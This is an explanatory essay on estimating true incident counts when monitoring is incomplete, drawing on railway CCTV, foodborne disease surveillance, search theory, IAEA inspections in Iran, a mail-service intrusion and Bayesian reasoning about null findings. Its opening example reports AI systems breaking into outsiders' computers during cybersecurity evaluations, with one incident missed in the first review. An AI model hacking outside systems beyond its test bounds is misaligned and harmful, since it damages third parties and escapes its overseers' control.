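# How to interpret incident findings when monitoring is incomplete

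## How an event becomes a finding

Incident investigators try to establish what harm occurred, how much of it there was and what form it took, but they rarely see all of it. Cameras point elsewhere, patients stay at home, computer systems delete their logs, and most surviving records go unread. Monitoring is incomplete whenever harm can occur without anyone learning of it, and by that standard nearly all monitoring is incomplete. An investigation produces a set of findings, but the actual events may be more numerous or distributed differently across time and place.

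Suppose a company tests AI systems and stores a record of each test run. After an accident at a competitor, it reviews its own records and finds three incidents in which a system broke into outsiders' computers. The company can safely say that it found three incidents, but the review alone does not establish that there were only three. This example is based on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later had to add a fourth incident, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

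An investigator in that position has to work out whether harm occurred, how much of it there was, and what pattern it followed (when, where, against whom, through which systems). One well-confirmed incident is enough to show that harm occurred, even if monitoring was poor. Estimating the amount requires some idea of what share of events become findings. Identifying the pattern also requires some idea of whether that share differs between places and periods. If all three incidents date from the spring, harm may have been more common then, or the company may only have started keeping logs then.

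The count also depends on what is treated as one case. US disease surveillance counts a mother and her newborn with listeriosis, a bacterial infection usually caught from food, as one case. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, counted two wherever both were infected or ill. Either choice is acceptable, but a reader who compares the two counts without knowing about this difference will see an increase that did not happen.

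### The detection chain

An event becomes a finding only if it is, in turn, covered by monitoring, signalled, recorded, kept, examined and recognised. This series of stages is called the detection chain.

Britain has unusually good figures on where such losses occur in railway crime cases. At the end of each investigation, British Transport Police ask the supervising officer whether camera footage was useful and, if it was not, why not. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, analysed the answers for 251,195 crimes recorded between 2011 and 2015.

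The largest single loss came from the 29.2% of cases in which the crime happened where there was no camera coverage. The odds of having footage were about 86% lower beside the tracks than in a station.

A covered event must then produce a signal that the monitor can detect. A patient whose infection causes no symptoms has no reason to see a doctor, even with a clinic next door. On the railways, officers watched the footage but did not find the incident in 10.5% of cases, and in another 4.9% the images were too poor to use.

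Next, a person or a machine has to record the signal. The railway police lost only 2.4% of cases to faulty camera systems. The loss can be far greater where recording depends on people coming forward. Only about 22% of foodborne illnesses in the United States lead to a medical visit and fewer than 5% to a specimen, according to the review *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health*. Illnesses without a specimen do not appear in laboratory records.

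Records also have to last until someone needs them. Camera systems overwrite old footage, and in 2.9% of cases the police sought it too late. Train systems often keep recordings for less time than other systems, so the same delay is more likely to lose footage there.

Then somebody has to examine the record. Officers never requested the footage in 20.1% of cases, several times the share lost to faults and overwriting combined. This is sometimes sensible. If a bicycle disappeared at an unknown time during a week, an officer would have a week of footage to search. Ashby found that police were less likely to have a recording of a crime when it could have happened over a longer period.

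Finally, the person looking has to recognise the event as a harm. Inspectors at the US health department checked whether hospitals' own reporting systems contained harm events that the inspectors had already identified in patients, and half were missing (HHS OIG, *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*). In 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harmful, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The stages can also occur in a different order, since a nurse must recognise an injury as harm before she reports it, but the order doesn't change the final share of events that get through all the stages.

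Ashby's percentages describe evidence lost about crimes that the police already knew of, so they exclude thefts that no passenger reported. "Useful" footage also does not necessarily mean that the crime was detected. The figures show the stages at which evidence is lost, but not what share of all railway crime comes to light.

Public health researchers commonly divide the chain from illness to recorded case into two parts. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses "under-ascertainment" for sick people who never contact a health service, and "under-reporting" for those who do, but whom the service misdiagnoses or fails to report to the surveillance body. The division is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Better laboratories, for example, don't help detect people who never seek care.

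### Coverage, sensitivity and the other measures

Coverage is the share of places, times, systems or records in which anyone could have noticed a harm. Detection probability is the chance that a harm that occurred makes it through every stage of detection and becomes a finding. People often quote coverage as if it were detection probability. But a theft at night on a street covered by a camera can still go undetected because the street lamp is out, the disk is full, or nobody plays the recording. In the Australian study *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, two-thirds of investigators received footage of a suspect, but only one-third received footage of the incident.

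The share of streets with cameras may differ from the share of thefts the cameras cover. Cameras on 80% of streets may cover nearly all thefts if the council put them where thefts happen, or far fewer than 80% if thieves have learned where the cameras are.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that a monitor or reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Both count only the cases that reach the monitor or reviewer, so almost all harmful cases can go unreported even when the monitor is very sensitive. For example, Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, put the sensitivity of the laboratory test at about 79% but estimated that only 5.6% of infections in the first months of the pandemic became reported cases.

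The search frame is the set of places or records that a search covered. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. It is the right denominator for a rate, because three incidents in a thousand runs are a much worse record than three in a hundred thousand. The search frame can easily omit some of those occasions. A company may try to list every run in which its system could have reached the internet, search the whole list carefully, and still miss an incident because the list was incomplete. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's first review missed its fourth incident this way.

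Sometimes the difference is deliberate. The main US surveillance network for foodborne disease actively collects laboratory results at ten sites that cover about 15% of the population. Scallan Walter and colleagues applied the rates of confirmed *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli* infections at those sites to the whole country. This is valid if the other 85% of Americans resemble the people at the ten sites, after adjusting for year and location, but more thorough monitoring within the sites cannot show that they do.

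### A worked example

Suppose that 80% of events fall within coverage. Equipment or staff record 70% of those, 90% of the records survive, and reviewers examine and recognise half of the surviving ones. Each rate is a share of what came through the stage before, so the rates multiply:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.252

Out of forty events, 32 fall within coverage, about 22 leave a record, 20 of the records survive, and ten become findings, or about 25% of the events. Ten findings therefore suggest roughly forty events (10 ÷ 0.252), with a margin of error that the division does not show. Epidemiologists scale up their counts in the same way. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* uses a "multiplication factor" of 1/x, where x is the probability of passing from one level of the reporting system to the next.

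None of the four rates looks alarming on its own, but their product is low. Ashby's counts show the same pattern when the rates are multiplied in sequence. Excluding the crimes for which supervisors cited missing cameras leaves 71% of cases. Officers requested footage in 72% of those, obtained it in 89% of the cases where they requested it, and found it useful in 65% of the cases where they obtained it. Footage was therefore useful in 29% of all cases.

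The example also shows that the number of findings can change when the amount of harm does not. If the reviewers recognised every harmful event in the surviving records, findings would double from ten to twenty, but the total number of harmful events would still be forty.

This reasoning assumes that the investigator knows the rates. Those in the example are stipulated, but real ones have to be estimated, and Desta and colleagues acknowledge in their Toronto study how hard that can be. They multiplied six shares: 83% of infected people had symptoms, 43% of those met the criteria for a test, 37% of those sought care, 70% of those got a test, 79% of the tests came out positive, and 80% of the positives reached the health authority. They estimated 18 infections for each reported case (12 to 29 between the 5th and 95th percentiles), so 5,530 reported cases represented nearly 100,000 infections.

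The 70% is the weak point in this estimate. The researchers' own online, self-selected survey suggested that only about 20% of people who sought care got a test. They judged this implausibly low, used it as a minimum, and took 75% from a study of an earlier influenza pandemic as the most likely value. If 20% were right, the same multiplication would give about 60 infections per reported case. A separate survey of antibodies in blood implied 11 infections per reported case, with an interval from 2 to 47. That is evidence against 60, but the interval is too wide to distinguish 10 from 30.

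The calculation also assumes that the same rates apply to every event, which is seldom true. In the surveys that *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011) used for an earlier set of national estimates, people with bloody diarrhoea sought medical care 35% of the time and people with milder diarrhoea 18% of the time. The rates vary much more between diseases. To allow for missed diagnoses, the 2025 estimates by Scallan Walter and colleagues multiply confirmed cases of invasive listeriosis by 1.7 and confirmed *Campylobacter* infections by 52.8, so ten confirmed cases imply 17 illnesses for listeriosis and more than 500 for *Campylobacter*.

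Suppose the forty events in the worked example consist of ten severe ones, each with a 70% chance of becoming a finding, and thirty mild ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, seven severe events and three mild ones become findings, so the overall detection probability is again 25% and the estimated total of forty is still correct. But seven in ten findings are severe, although only a quarter of the events were, so an investigator who multiplies each group by four will estimate 28 severe events and 12 mild ones. The investigator also can't apply the 25% to a year with a different mix of events. If forty mild events and no severe ones occur, four become findings on average, and multiplying by four gives an estimate of only sixteen events.

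### Counts that are too high

Losses along the chain make a count too low. False positives, which are harmless cases that a monitor or reviewer mistakes for harmful ones, can make it too high, even when the monitor is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose that 10,000 records contain 40 harmful ones, and that a monitor has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 30 of the harmful records and 1% of the 9,960 harmless ones, or about 100. Reporting all of these roughly 130 flags as incidents would overstate the number of harmful records more than threefold, even though the monitor missed a quarter of them. Duplicates also inflate the count, as when two departments each file a report on the same accident.

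Scaling up then multiplies the false findings along with the true ones. If two of the ten findings in the worked example are false, the eight real ones represent about 32 events instead of 40.

False positives matter more when most of what a monitor examines is harmless. Scallan Walter and colleagues did not adjust for specificity. They reasoned that their figures came from people who had sought medical care, so the pathogen the laboratory identified was the most likely cause of the illness. That argument is reasonable for patients who are already sick, but much weaker for a monitor that reads every record a company keeps, because nearly all of those records are harmless. Someone has to check that monitor's flags by hand before they count as findings, and the checker will reject some real incidents along with the false alarms.

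## What weather, access limits and sensor gaps do to detection

The worked example used fixed rates, but real rates change with conditions. A lookout who spots most swimmers on a calm afternoon will miss most of them in a gale. Weather, refused access and sensor gaps are common reasons monitoring detects fewer incidents than usual.

### Weather

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost or hidden objects, best explains how weather affects detection. It began in the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines during the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, worked out the basic formulas.

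A lookout on a ship spots some distant objects and misses some close ones. Searchers summarise this performance in one number, the sweep width. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* defines it as the width of the strip for which the number of objects missed inside equals the number detected outside. A crew with a sweep width of two miles may spot some rafts three miles off and miss others at half a mile, but it finds as many overall as a crew that would spot every raft within one mile on either side and none beyond.

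Sweep width (W) times track length (L) gives the area that the crew effectively sweeps. Dividing that by the size of the search area (A) gives the coverage factor:

C = W × L ÷ A

For a ship that sails evenly spaced parallel lines, C also equals the sweep width divided by the distance between the lines, as in Integrated Publishing's *Search and Rescue Fundamentals*. C measures effort rather than coverage, and it can rise above 1 if the crew searches the same water repeatedly.

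Koopman asked how likely a crew is to find an object if its track wanders over the area at random. Cut the track into n short pieces and scatter them independently. Each piece sweeps an area of W × L ÷ n, so it misses an object somewhere in the search area with probability 1 − C/n. All the pieces miss it with probability (1 − C/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−C) as the pieces get shorter. The detection probability is therefore:

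P = 1 − exp(−C)

When coverage (C) is 1, the crew has swept an area equal to the search area, but the probability of detection (P) is only 63%, because a random track crosses some patches several times and others never. The formula also assumes that the object is in the search area and that a lookout who sights it will recognise and report it.

Weather changes the sweep width, W. Waves hide a swimmer's head, and whitecaps distract observers. If rough seas halve W and the crew sails the same track, C falls from 1 to 0.5 and P falls to 39%. If rough seas cut W to a quarter of its original value, P falls to 22%.

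Those reductions are realistic. The *IAMSAR Manual Volume III*, the volume of the international search-and-rescue manual written for ships at sea, gives weather correction factors for a person in the water and for a life raft. The probabilities below come from applying Koopman's formula to a search that would have had C = 1 in calm weather.

| Conditions | Factor for a person in the water | Detection probability | Factor for a life raft | Detection probability |
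|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind up to 15 knots, seas up to 1 m | 1.0 | 63% | 1.0 | 63% |
| Wind 15–25 knots, or seas 1–1.5 m | 0.5 | 39% | 0.9 | 59% |
| Wind over 25 knots, or seas over 1.5 m | 0.25 | 22% | 0.6 | 45% |

A gale hampers a search for a swimmer far more than a search for a raft, so recording that a search took place "in poor conditions" isn't enough. The manual applies the factors to the spacing between tracks, so ships should sail closer lines in bad weather. This keeps C at 1, but cutting the spacing to a quarter means sailing four times the distance to cover the same area. A crew without four times the hours has to search a smaller area or accept a lower chance of success.

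Averaging the conditions before calculating P overstates the chance of detection. Suppose a crew searches half the area in calm weather with C = 1 and the other half in a gale with C = 0.25. The average coverage factor is 0.625, for which the formula gives a detection probability of 46%. But the probabilities for the two halves are 63% and 22%, which average 43%. The investigator should calculate P separately for each set of conditions and then average the results.

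Koopman's random track model underestimates the chance of detection for a crew that keeps to neat parallel lines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* also covers his inverse cube model, in which the chance of a sighting at any moment falls with the cube of the distance. Under that model, a search along parallel lines has a 79% chance of detection at C = 1, 47% at C = 0.5 and 25% at C = 0.25. The choice of model matters less when bad weather weakens the search, because the two estimates differ by 16 percentage points in calm weather but by only about three in a gale.

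The sweep width is usually the bigger uncertainty. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that planners need to know how each sensor performs at every distance, for every combination of object and environmental condition, and that measuring this takes exceptional resources. Without such measurements, planners can only make an educated guess at how to correct for weather. *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments*, also from the Coast Guard, describes how to take them on land, with objects as large as an adult's body and as small as a glove.

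Weather can also prevent a sensor from detecting an incident at all. Radar satellites detect oil slicks as dark patches on a brighter sea, because oil damps the ripples, a few centimetres long, that reflect radar back to the satellite. In winds below about 2 or 3 metres per second, clean water has few ripples and looks dark too. Above roughly 10 to 14 metres per second, depending on the oil, breaking waves mix the slick into the water and the wind raises ripples faster than the oil can damp them.

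Radar can't detect oil slicks in a flat calm, although those conditions are ideal for a lookout. Calm also produces false positives, because a patch of still water can look like a slick. Investigators should exclude satellite passes made when the wind was too weak or too strong for detection from the count of searches, instead of recording them as passes that found clean sea. If ships discharge oil more often in storms, satellites will miss a larger share of slicks than the share of stormy days suggests.

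Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, which clouds scatter before it reaches the camera. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through cloud. If an optical satellite passes over a place every five days and cloud hides it on 60% of passes, clear images will be 12.5 days apart on average. But cloudy days come in runs, so a rainy season can hide a place for weeks or months, and a fire or spill that begins and ends in that time may not appear in any image. Seasonal cloud can also make harm appear to rise and fall when only visibility has changed.

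### Access limits

The party under investigation often decides what access investigators get. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, has documented one such case in Iran in unusual detail.

IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material at a site, then use seals, cameras and repeat visits to establish that nobody has moved it since. The agency calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If that continuity breaks, inspectors can no longer rely on earlier measurements to show what is at the site now.

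Iran restricted monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency in stages. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras kept recording under an arrangement to store the data, but inspectors could not see the recordings. Because the recordings were stored, a later agreement to give inspectors access might have filled much of the gap.

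That possibility ended in June 2022, when Iran asked the agency to remove its equipment. The agency took out 27 cameras, a device that monitored uranium enrichment at Natanz and another that measured flow at a heavy-water plant, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). From then on there were no recordings to recover. Some data on the production of centrifuge parts had already gone missing by then, and the IAEA wrote that month that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about that production. (Centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.)

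Inspectors still visited Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed several nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The gap in inspections began as a safety precaution and continued because Iran refused to cooperate, so a record that gives only one cause would be misleading.

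Some sites were open to inspectors for part of the period. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reported that, after an agreement in September 2025, Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. Iran declared the agreement over in November 2025, and new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted inspections again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that, as of 19 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025.

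The IAEA has never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. It had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The agency has used commercial satellite images as a partial substitute. They showed damage to buildings and, in early 2026, regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. But the images cannot show what any vehicle carried through the entrance or what is in the containers inside, which the agency needs to know.

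The agency therefore said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It withheld the assurance that its inspections normally provide, but did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to weapons or that diversion was unlikely.

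The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) deals separately with material that Iran may never have declared. The agency could give no credible assurance that such material was absent unless Iran applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Readmitting inspectors to the bombed sites could therefore help account for the declared uranium, but it would not show that Iran had no other uranium.

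In the same report, the agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% required for weapons-grade material. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The agency estimated the other 8 kg from information supplied by Iran and how the plants had run in the past. A year later, the agency wrote that it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. Writing that Iran "has" 440.9 kg therefore presents an estimate for one day in 2025 as a current figure.

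If Iran reopened every site tomorrow, inspectors could weigh and analyse the uranium there. A total close to the old estimate would be good evidence that the declared material had stayed in Iran's stores, but it would not show whether Iran had enriched more elsewhere in the meantime. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the bombing may have destroyed or buried some of the material, and a discrepancy of a few kilograms could come from error in the estimate.

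Centrifuges are a worse problem because inspectors have not been able to follow their manufacture since February 2021, so they have no reliable total to compare with the machines Iran might show them. In 2022 the agency expected "considerable challenges" in reconciling Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with the situation before the gap, even if Iran supplied all its records, inspectors applied extra checks, and the stored camera data proved complete and accurate.

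By September 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it would never restore its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. But in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it wrote that its more recent loss of continuity of knowledge about enriched uranium urgently needed attention. This is probably because inspectors can still measure a stock of uranium late if they can find it, but they cannot go back and observe centrifuges being made in 2023.

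Inspectors readmitted to a hospital in June can see June's patients, but not how staff treated patients in March, when the inspectors had no access. The March records may help, but the hospital wrote them while nobody was checking, so the inspectors need to compare them with evidence the hospital doesn't control, such as pharmacy deliveries or patients' own accounts.

### Sensor gaps

A sensor can miss an event even in good weather and with full access, because of how it works or how somebody set it up. "Sensor" here includes software that writes a log. The main types of gap are outages, saturation, fixed schedules, short retention and records that nobody collected.

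Sensor outages are most damaging when nobody notices them, because a failed sensor and a quiet street leave the same empty record. Many devices therefore send a regular test signal, or "heartbeat". If the heartbeat stopped at 02:10 and resumed at 05:40, an investigator knows that the empty record between those times is not evidence that the street was quiet.

Saturation happens when events arrive faster than a sensor can register them. A Geiger counter, which detects radiation, needs a brief recovery time after each count, and it ignores whatever arrives during it. If the true rate is n per second and the recovery time is t seconds, a simple model gives the recorded rate m:

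m = n ÷ (1 + n × t)

A radiation counter that needs a ten-thousandth of a second to recover after each particle registers 909 particles per second when 1,000 arrive, 5,000 when 10,000 arrive, and 9,091 when 100,000 arrive. Its detection probability falls from 91% to 50% to 9% as the radiation gets stronger. The reading never exceeds 10,000 per second, so a reading near that ceiling could mean almost any higher level. Review teams have a similar limit. A team that can review 50 alerts a day will review 50 whether 60 or 600 come in, so its count will look steady while the number of alerts grows tenfold.

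Some sensors record only at fixed times. If a satellite passes once every 24 hours and a fire burns visibly for six, the satellite has a 25% chance (6 ÷ 24) of detecting it, provided fires are equally likely to start at any hour. That assumption is often wrong. If farmers burn stubble in the afternoon and the satellite passes at ten in the morning, it may detect almost none of the fires, and more months of data from the same hour will not correct the undercount.

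When records are kept only briefly, as with the footage the railway police lost, the result of a search depends on when it is done. With 90-day retention, a log still holds everything it recorded about an event two months ago but nothing about one four months ago, so an investigator reviewing the past year can see only a quarter of it. Long-running harms are easy to misdate because the earliest trace in the log may be only the oldest entry not yet deleted, and the harm may have begun before it.

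Finally, a system may never record the event. Investigators cannot later recover the missing record, and they may not realise that it could have existed. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major cyber incidents, described an example in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

In May and June 2023, hackers whom the board linked to China broke into mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The service accepted the tokens as genuine, so the break-ins did not produce the failed log-ins that security staff usually look for.

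State Department staff noticed the activity because of MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to mailbox contents. They had written their own alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for this log. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

They could write the rule only because the department paid for a premium licence. Customers without one could not use the log. In a July 2023 advisory, *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI wrote that they knew of no other audit log or event that would have revealed the activity. A victim with a cheaper licence therefore had almost no chance of detecting the intrusion through its own monitoring, however skilled its analysts were.

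This would have distorted any count based on victims' own reports, because those reports would mostly have reflected which customers had bought the better licence. Microsoft was able to reach the fuller count of 22 organisations because the department's warning led it to investigate across its own systems, where a customer's licence mattered less.

Short log retention also limited the investigation. Microsoft could not establish how or when the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it suggested that they had taken it from data saved after a software crash, but it no longer had logs that would show the theft. It later acknowledged that it had not found any crash data containing the key. The board could therefore describe how the hackers used the key in much more detail than how they got it.

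Microsoft has since given standard customers more logs and doubled their default retention from 90 to 180 days. These changes help with later intrusions but do not provide logs missing from May 2023.

### What to record about each gap

An investigator should record when each gap started and ended, what it blinded, and how far it lowered the detection probability. The IAEA has a useful model in its September 2025 report, which lists the date of the last verification separately for each Iranian commitment. Some of the entries were:

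| What the agency was checking | Last verification |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at the main Natanz plant | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuels | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy-water production | February 2021 |

A single start date for "the gap in Iran" would be wrong for most rows in the table. A gap should start at the last good observation, even if the known failure came later. Bombs first fell on 13 June 2025, but the agency had last verified the uranium stocks almost four weeks earlier and had to estimate what happened in between. A gap ends when someone confirms that the monitor works again, which may be some time after a technician reconnects it. If records from the missing period might still be recoverable, the investigator should note where they are and when they will expire.

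A report should describe as specifically as possible what could not be monitored during a gap. If it says "The mail-access log was off for accounts on the standard licence, but the log-in records were complete", a later reader can work out which kinds of intrusion could have gone unseen and which should still have left a trace. "Logging was degraded in June" is too vague to be of much use. It also helps to note who or what caused the gap, because a gap that somebody chose is more likely to coincide with harm than one caused by a power cut.

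The effect of a monitoring gap on detection probability should be given as a number, or at least a range. Suppose a company's monitoring normally turns 60% of harmful events into findings, but was completely off for 9 days out of 90. If events were spread evenly over time, the detection probability for the whole period was 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. But if the company ran 30% of its tests in those nine days, and each test was equally likely to cause harm, the probability was 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. The gap should be weighted by exposure, which here is the share of tests run during it. Calendar time is only a substitute for that. With 21 findings, the estimated total is 39 events when weighted by days and 50 when weighted by tests.

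If nobody knows whether the monitor was off or only impaired during the gap, the investigator can calculate an estimate for each extreme. If the monitor worked normally throughout, the detection probability was 60%, and the estimate from the 21 findings is 35 events. If it caught nothing during the gap, the estimate is 50. This range covers only the uncertainty about how well the monitor worked during the gap, and it assumes that harm was no more frequent per test during the gap than at other times.

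## What a search that found nothing shows

When a search finds nothing (a null finding), dividing the number of findings by the detection probability doesn't help, because it always gives zero. An investigator can still calculate an upper limit on the harm that the search could have missed. But a more basic question is whether a null finding makes it any less likely that harm occurred.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false when somebody has actually searched. For example, finding no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is a reason to think that no bear has visited recently. The paper discusses the motto's use by the astronomer Carl Sagan, against people who concluded that there was no intelligent life on other planets because nobody had found any, and by Donald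 Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, who applied it in 2002 to weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

### How far a null finding lowers the probability of harm

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability after a new observation. Let h be the probability of harm before the search, known as the prior. Let d be the detection probability, and f the probability that the search reports harm when none occurred. A search can find nothing because it missed real harm, which has probability h × (1 − d), or because there was no harm and no false alarm, which has probability (1 − h) × (1 − f). The probability of harm after a null finding is the first of these as a share of both:

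P(harm, given a null finding) = h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

The denominator is an average of (1 − d) and (1 − f), weighted by h and (1 − h). If (1 − d) is smaller than (1 − f), it is smaller than that average, so the result is less than h. A null finding therefore lowers the probability of harm whenever d is greater than f, that is, whenever the search was more likely to find something if harm had occurred than if it hadn't.

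The size of the drop depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the harm occurred divided by its probability if the harm did not occur. For a search that found nothing, this ratio is (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f). The odds of harm after the search are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose investigators search 100 companies, 50 of which had a harmful incident, and there are no false alarms. If the detection probability is 80%, the search finds 40 of the incidents and misses 10. It finds nothing at 60 companies, and 10 of those had an incident, so the probability of harm after a null finding is 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. If the detection probability is only 20%, the search misses 40 incidents and finds nothing at 90 companies, so the probability is 40 ÷ 90, or 44%, only slightly below the original 50%.

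Now suppose that the search has an 80% chance of detecting harm when its sensor is on, but there was a 30% chance that the sensor was off. The overall chance of detecting harm is then 0.7 × 80%, or 56%, and the probability of harm after a null finding is 31%. Averaging the results for a working sensor (17%) and a sensor that is off (50%), with weights of 70% and 30%, gives 27%. This is too low because the null finding raises the probability that the sensor was off from 30% to 42%. A sensor that is off always finds nothing, while a working one finds something in 40% of these cases.

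The sensor is therefore worth checking. The probability of harm falls to 17% if it was on, but goes back to 50% if it was off, because the search then provided no information.

The prior also matters. With no false alarms, the probability of harm after a null finding is:

| Probability before the search | 20% detection | 56% detection | 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 17% |
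| 90% | 88% | 80% | 64% |

An investigator who had strong reasons to suspect harm should still think it more likely than not after a search with an 80% chance of detecting it finds nothing. Two people who agree about the quality of a search can disagree about what happened because they started with different beliefs about how likely harm was.

Repeating a search helps if each attempt can fail for different reasons. If each search has a 20% chance of detecting harm that is present, two independent searches will both miss it 64% of the time. Finding nothing in both lowers a 50% prior probability of harm to 39%, and finding nothing in eight lowers it to 14%. But if every search uses the same sensor and it was off throughout, they all fail together. With a 30% chance of that, no number of repeated searches can lower the probability of harm from 50% to below 23%. Searching with a different kind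 of sensor would be more useful than a tenth search with the same one.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

Stephens's proof is essentially the one above, and it has three assumptions. The investigator must not already be certain that the harm occurred, since no evidence can reduce a probability of one. The sign the investigator looks for must be more probable if the harm occurred than if it didn't. And the investigator must consider all the available evidence. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, finding no tracks is not evidence for or against bears, because there would be no visible tracks either way.

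The proof also doesn't apply if nobody looked. A person who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is one. Similarly, a drug company that has never looked for side effects doesn't have even weak evidence that its drug is safe.

A null finding is harder to judge when someone else was supposed to do the looking. People often reason that if something had happened, they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that this reasoning is only as good as the coverage of their sources. Someone must have been in a position to find out, likely to report it, and had time to do so, and the report must have been likely to reach them. Goldberg's "coverage" therefore includes the whole detection chain, not just its first stage. Someone who follows the national news can safely conclude that no airliner crashed in her country last week,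 but not that nobody slipped in her local supermarket.

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) makes a similar point about records. If a railway timetable doesn't list a stop at Hatfield, we can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. But suppose the organiser of a staff picnic says that a colleague "hasn't said that he's not coming". He is probably coming if everybody has replied to the invitation, but if nobody has, his silence isn't evidence either way. Likewise, the value of an empty incident log as evidence depends on how many of the people who should record an incident in it would do so.

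### When a null finding is only weak evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses likelihoods to analyse the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. According to Strevens's summary in *Objective evidence and absence*, Sober concludes that the motto can't be literally true, so a charitable reader should take it to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence.

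Sober's main example is the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor and evolved gradually, intermediate forms must once have existed, but very few animals become fossils. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of finding a particular intermediate is 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.01% if they don't. Finding one favours common ancestry by 100 to 1, while not finding one favours separate ancestry by only about 1.01 to 1. Incident investigations have the same asymmetry. If an investigation detects 20% of real harms and raises a false alarm in 1% of cases without harm, a finding raises the probability of harm from 50% to 95%, while finding nothing lowers it only to 45%.

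Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, accepts common ancestry but argues that Sober has not addressed the most serious challenge from the fossil record. Weak null findings can add up. A hundred independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.99, have a combined ratio of 0.37, which is enough to lower a 50% probability to 27%. Establishing that they are independent is usually the hard part. If all the missing fossils would have been in the same kind of rock, and that rock has eroded, a hundred failed searches may provide little more evidence than one.

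Sober also argues that an investigator must allow for how the observations were selected. Suppose someone fishes a lake with a net that lets through anything shorter than ten inches, and every fish in the catch is longer than that. The catch would look the same if half the fish in the lake were small, so it doesn't favour the hypothesis that all of them are large. A company would make the same mistake if it judged road safety by whether any of its current drivers had died in a crash, because none would have, however dangerous the roads were.

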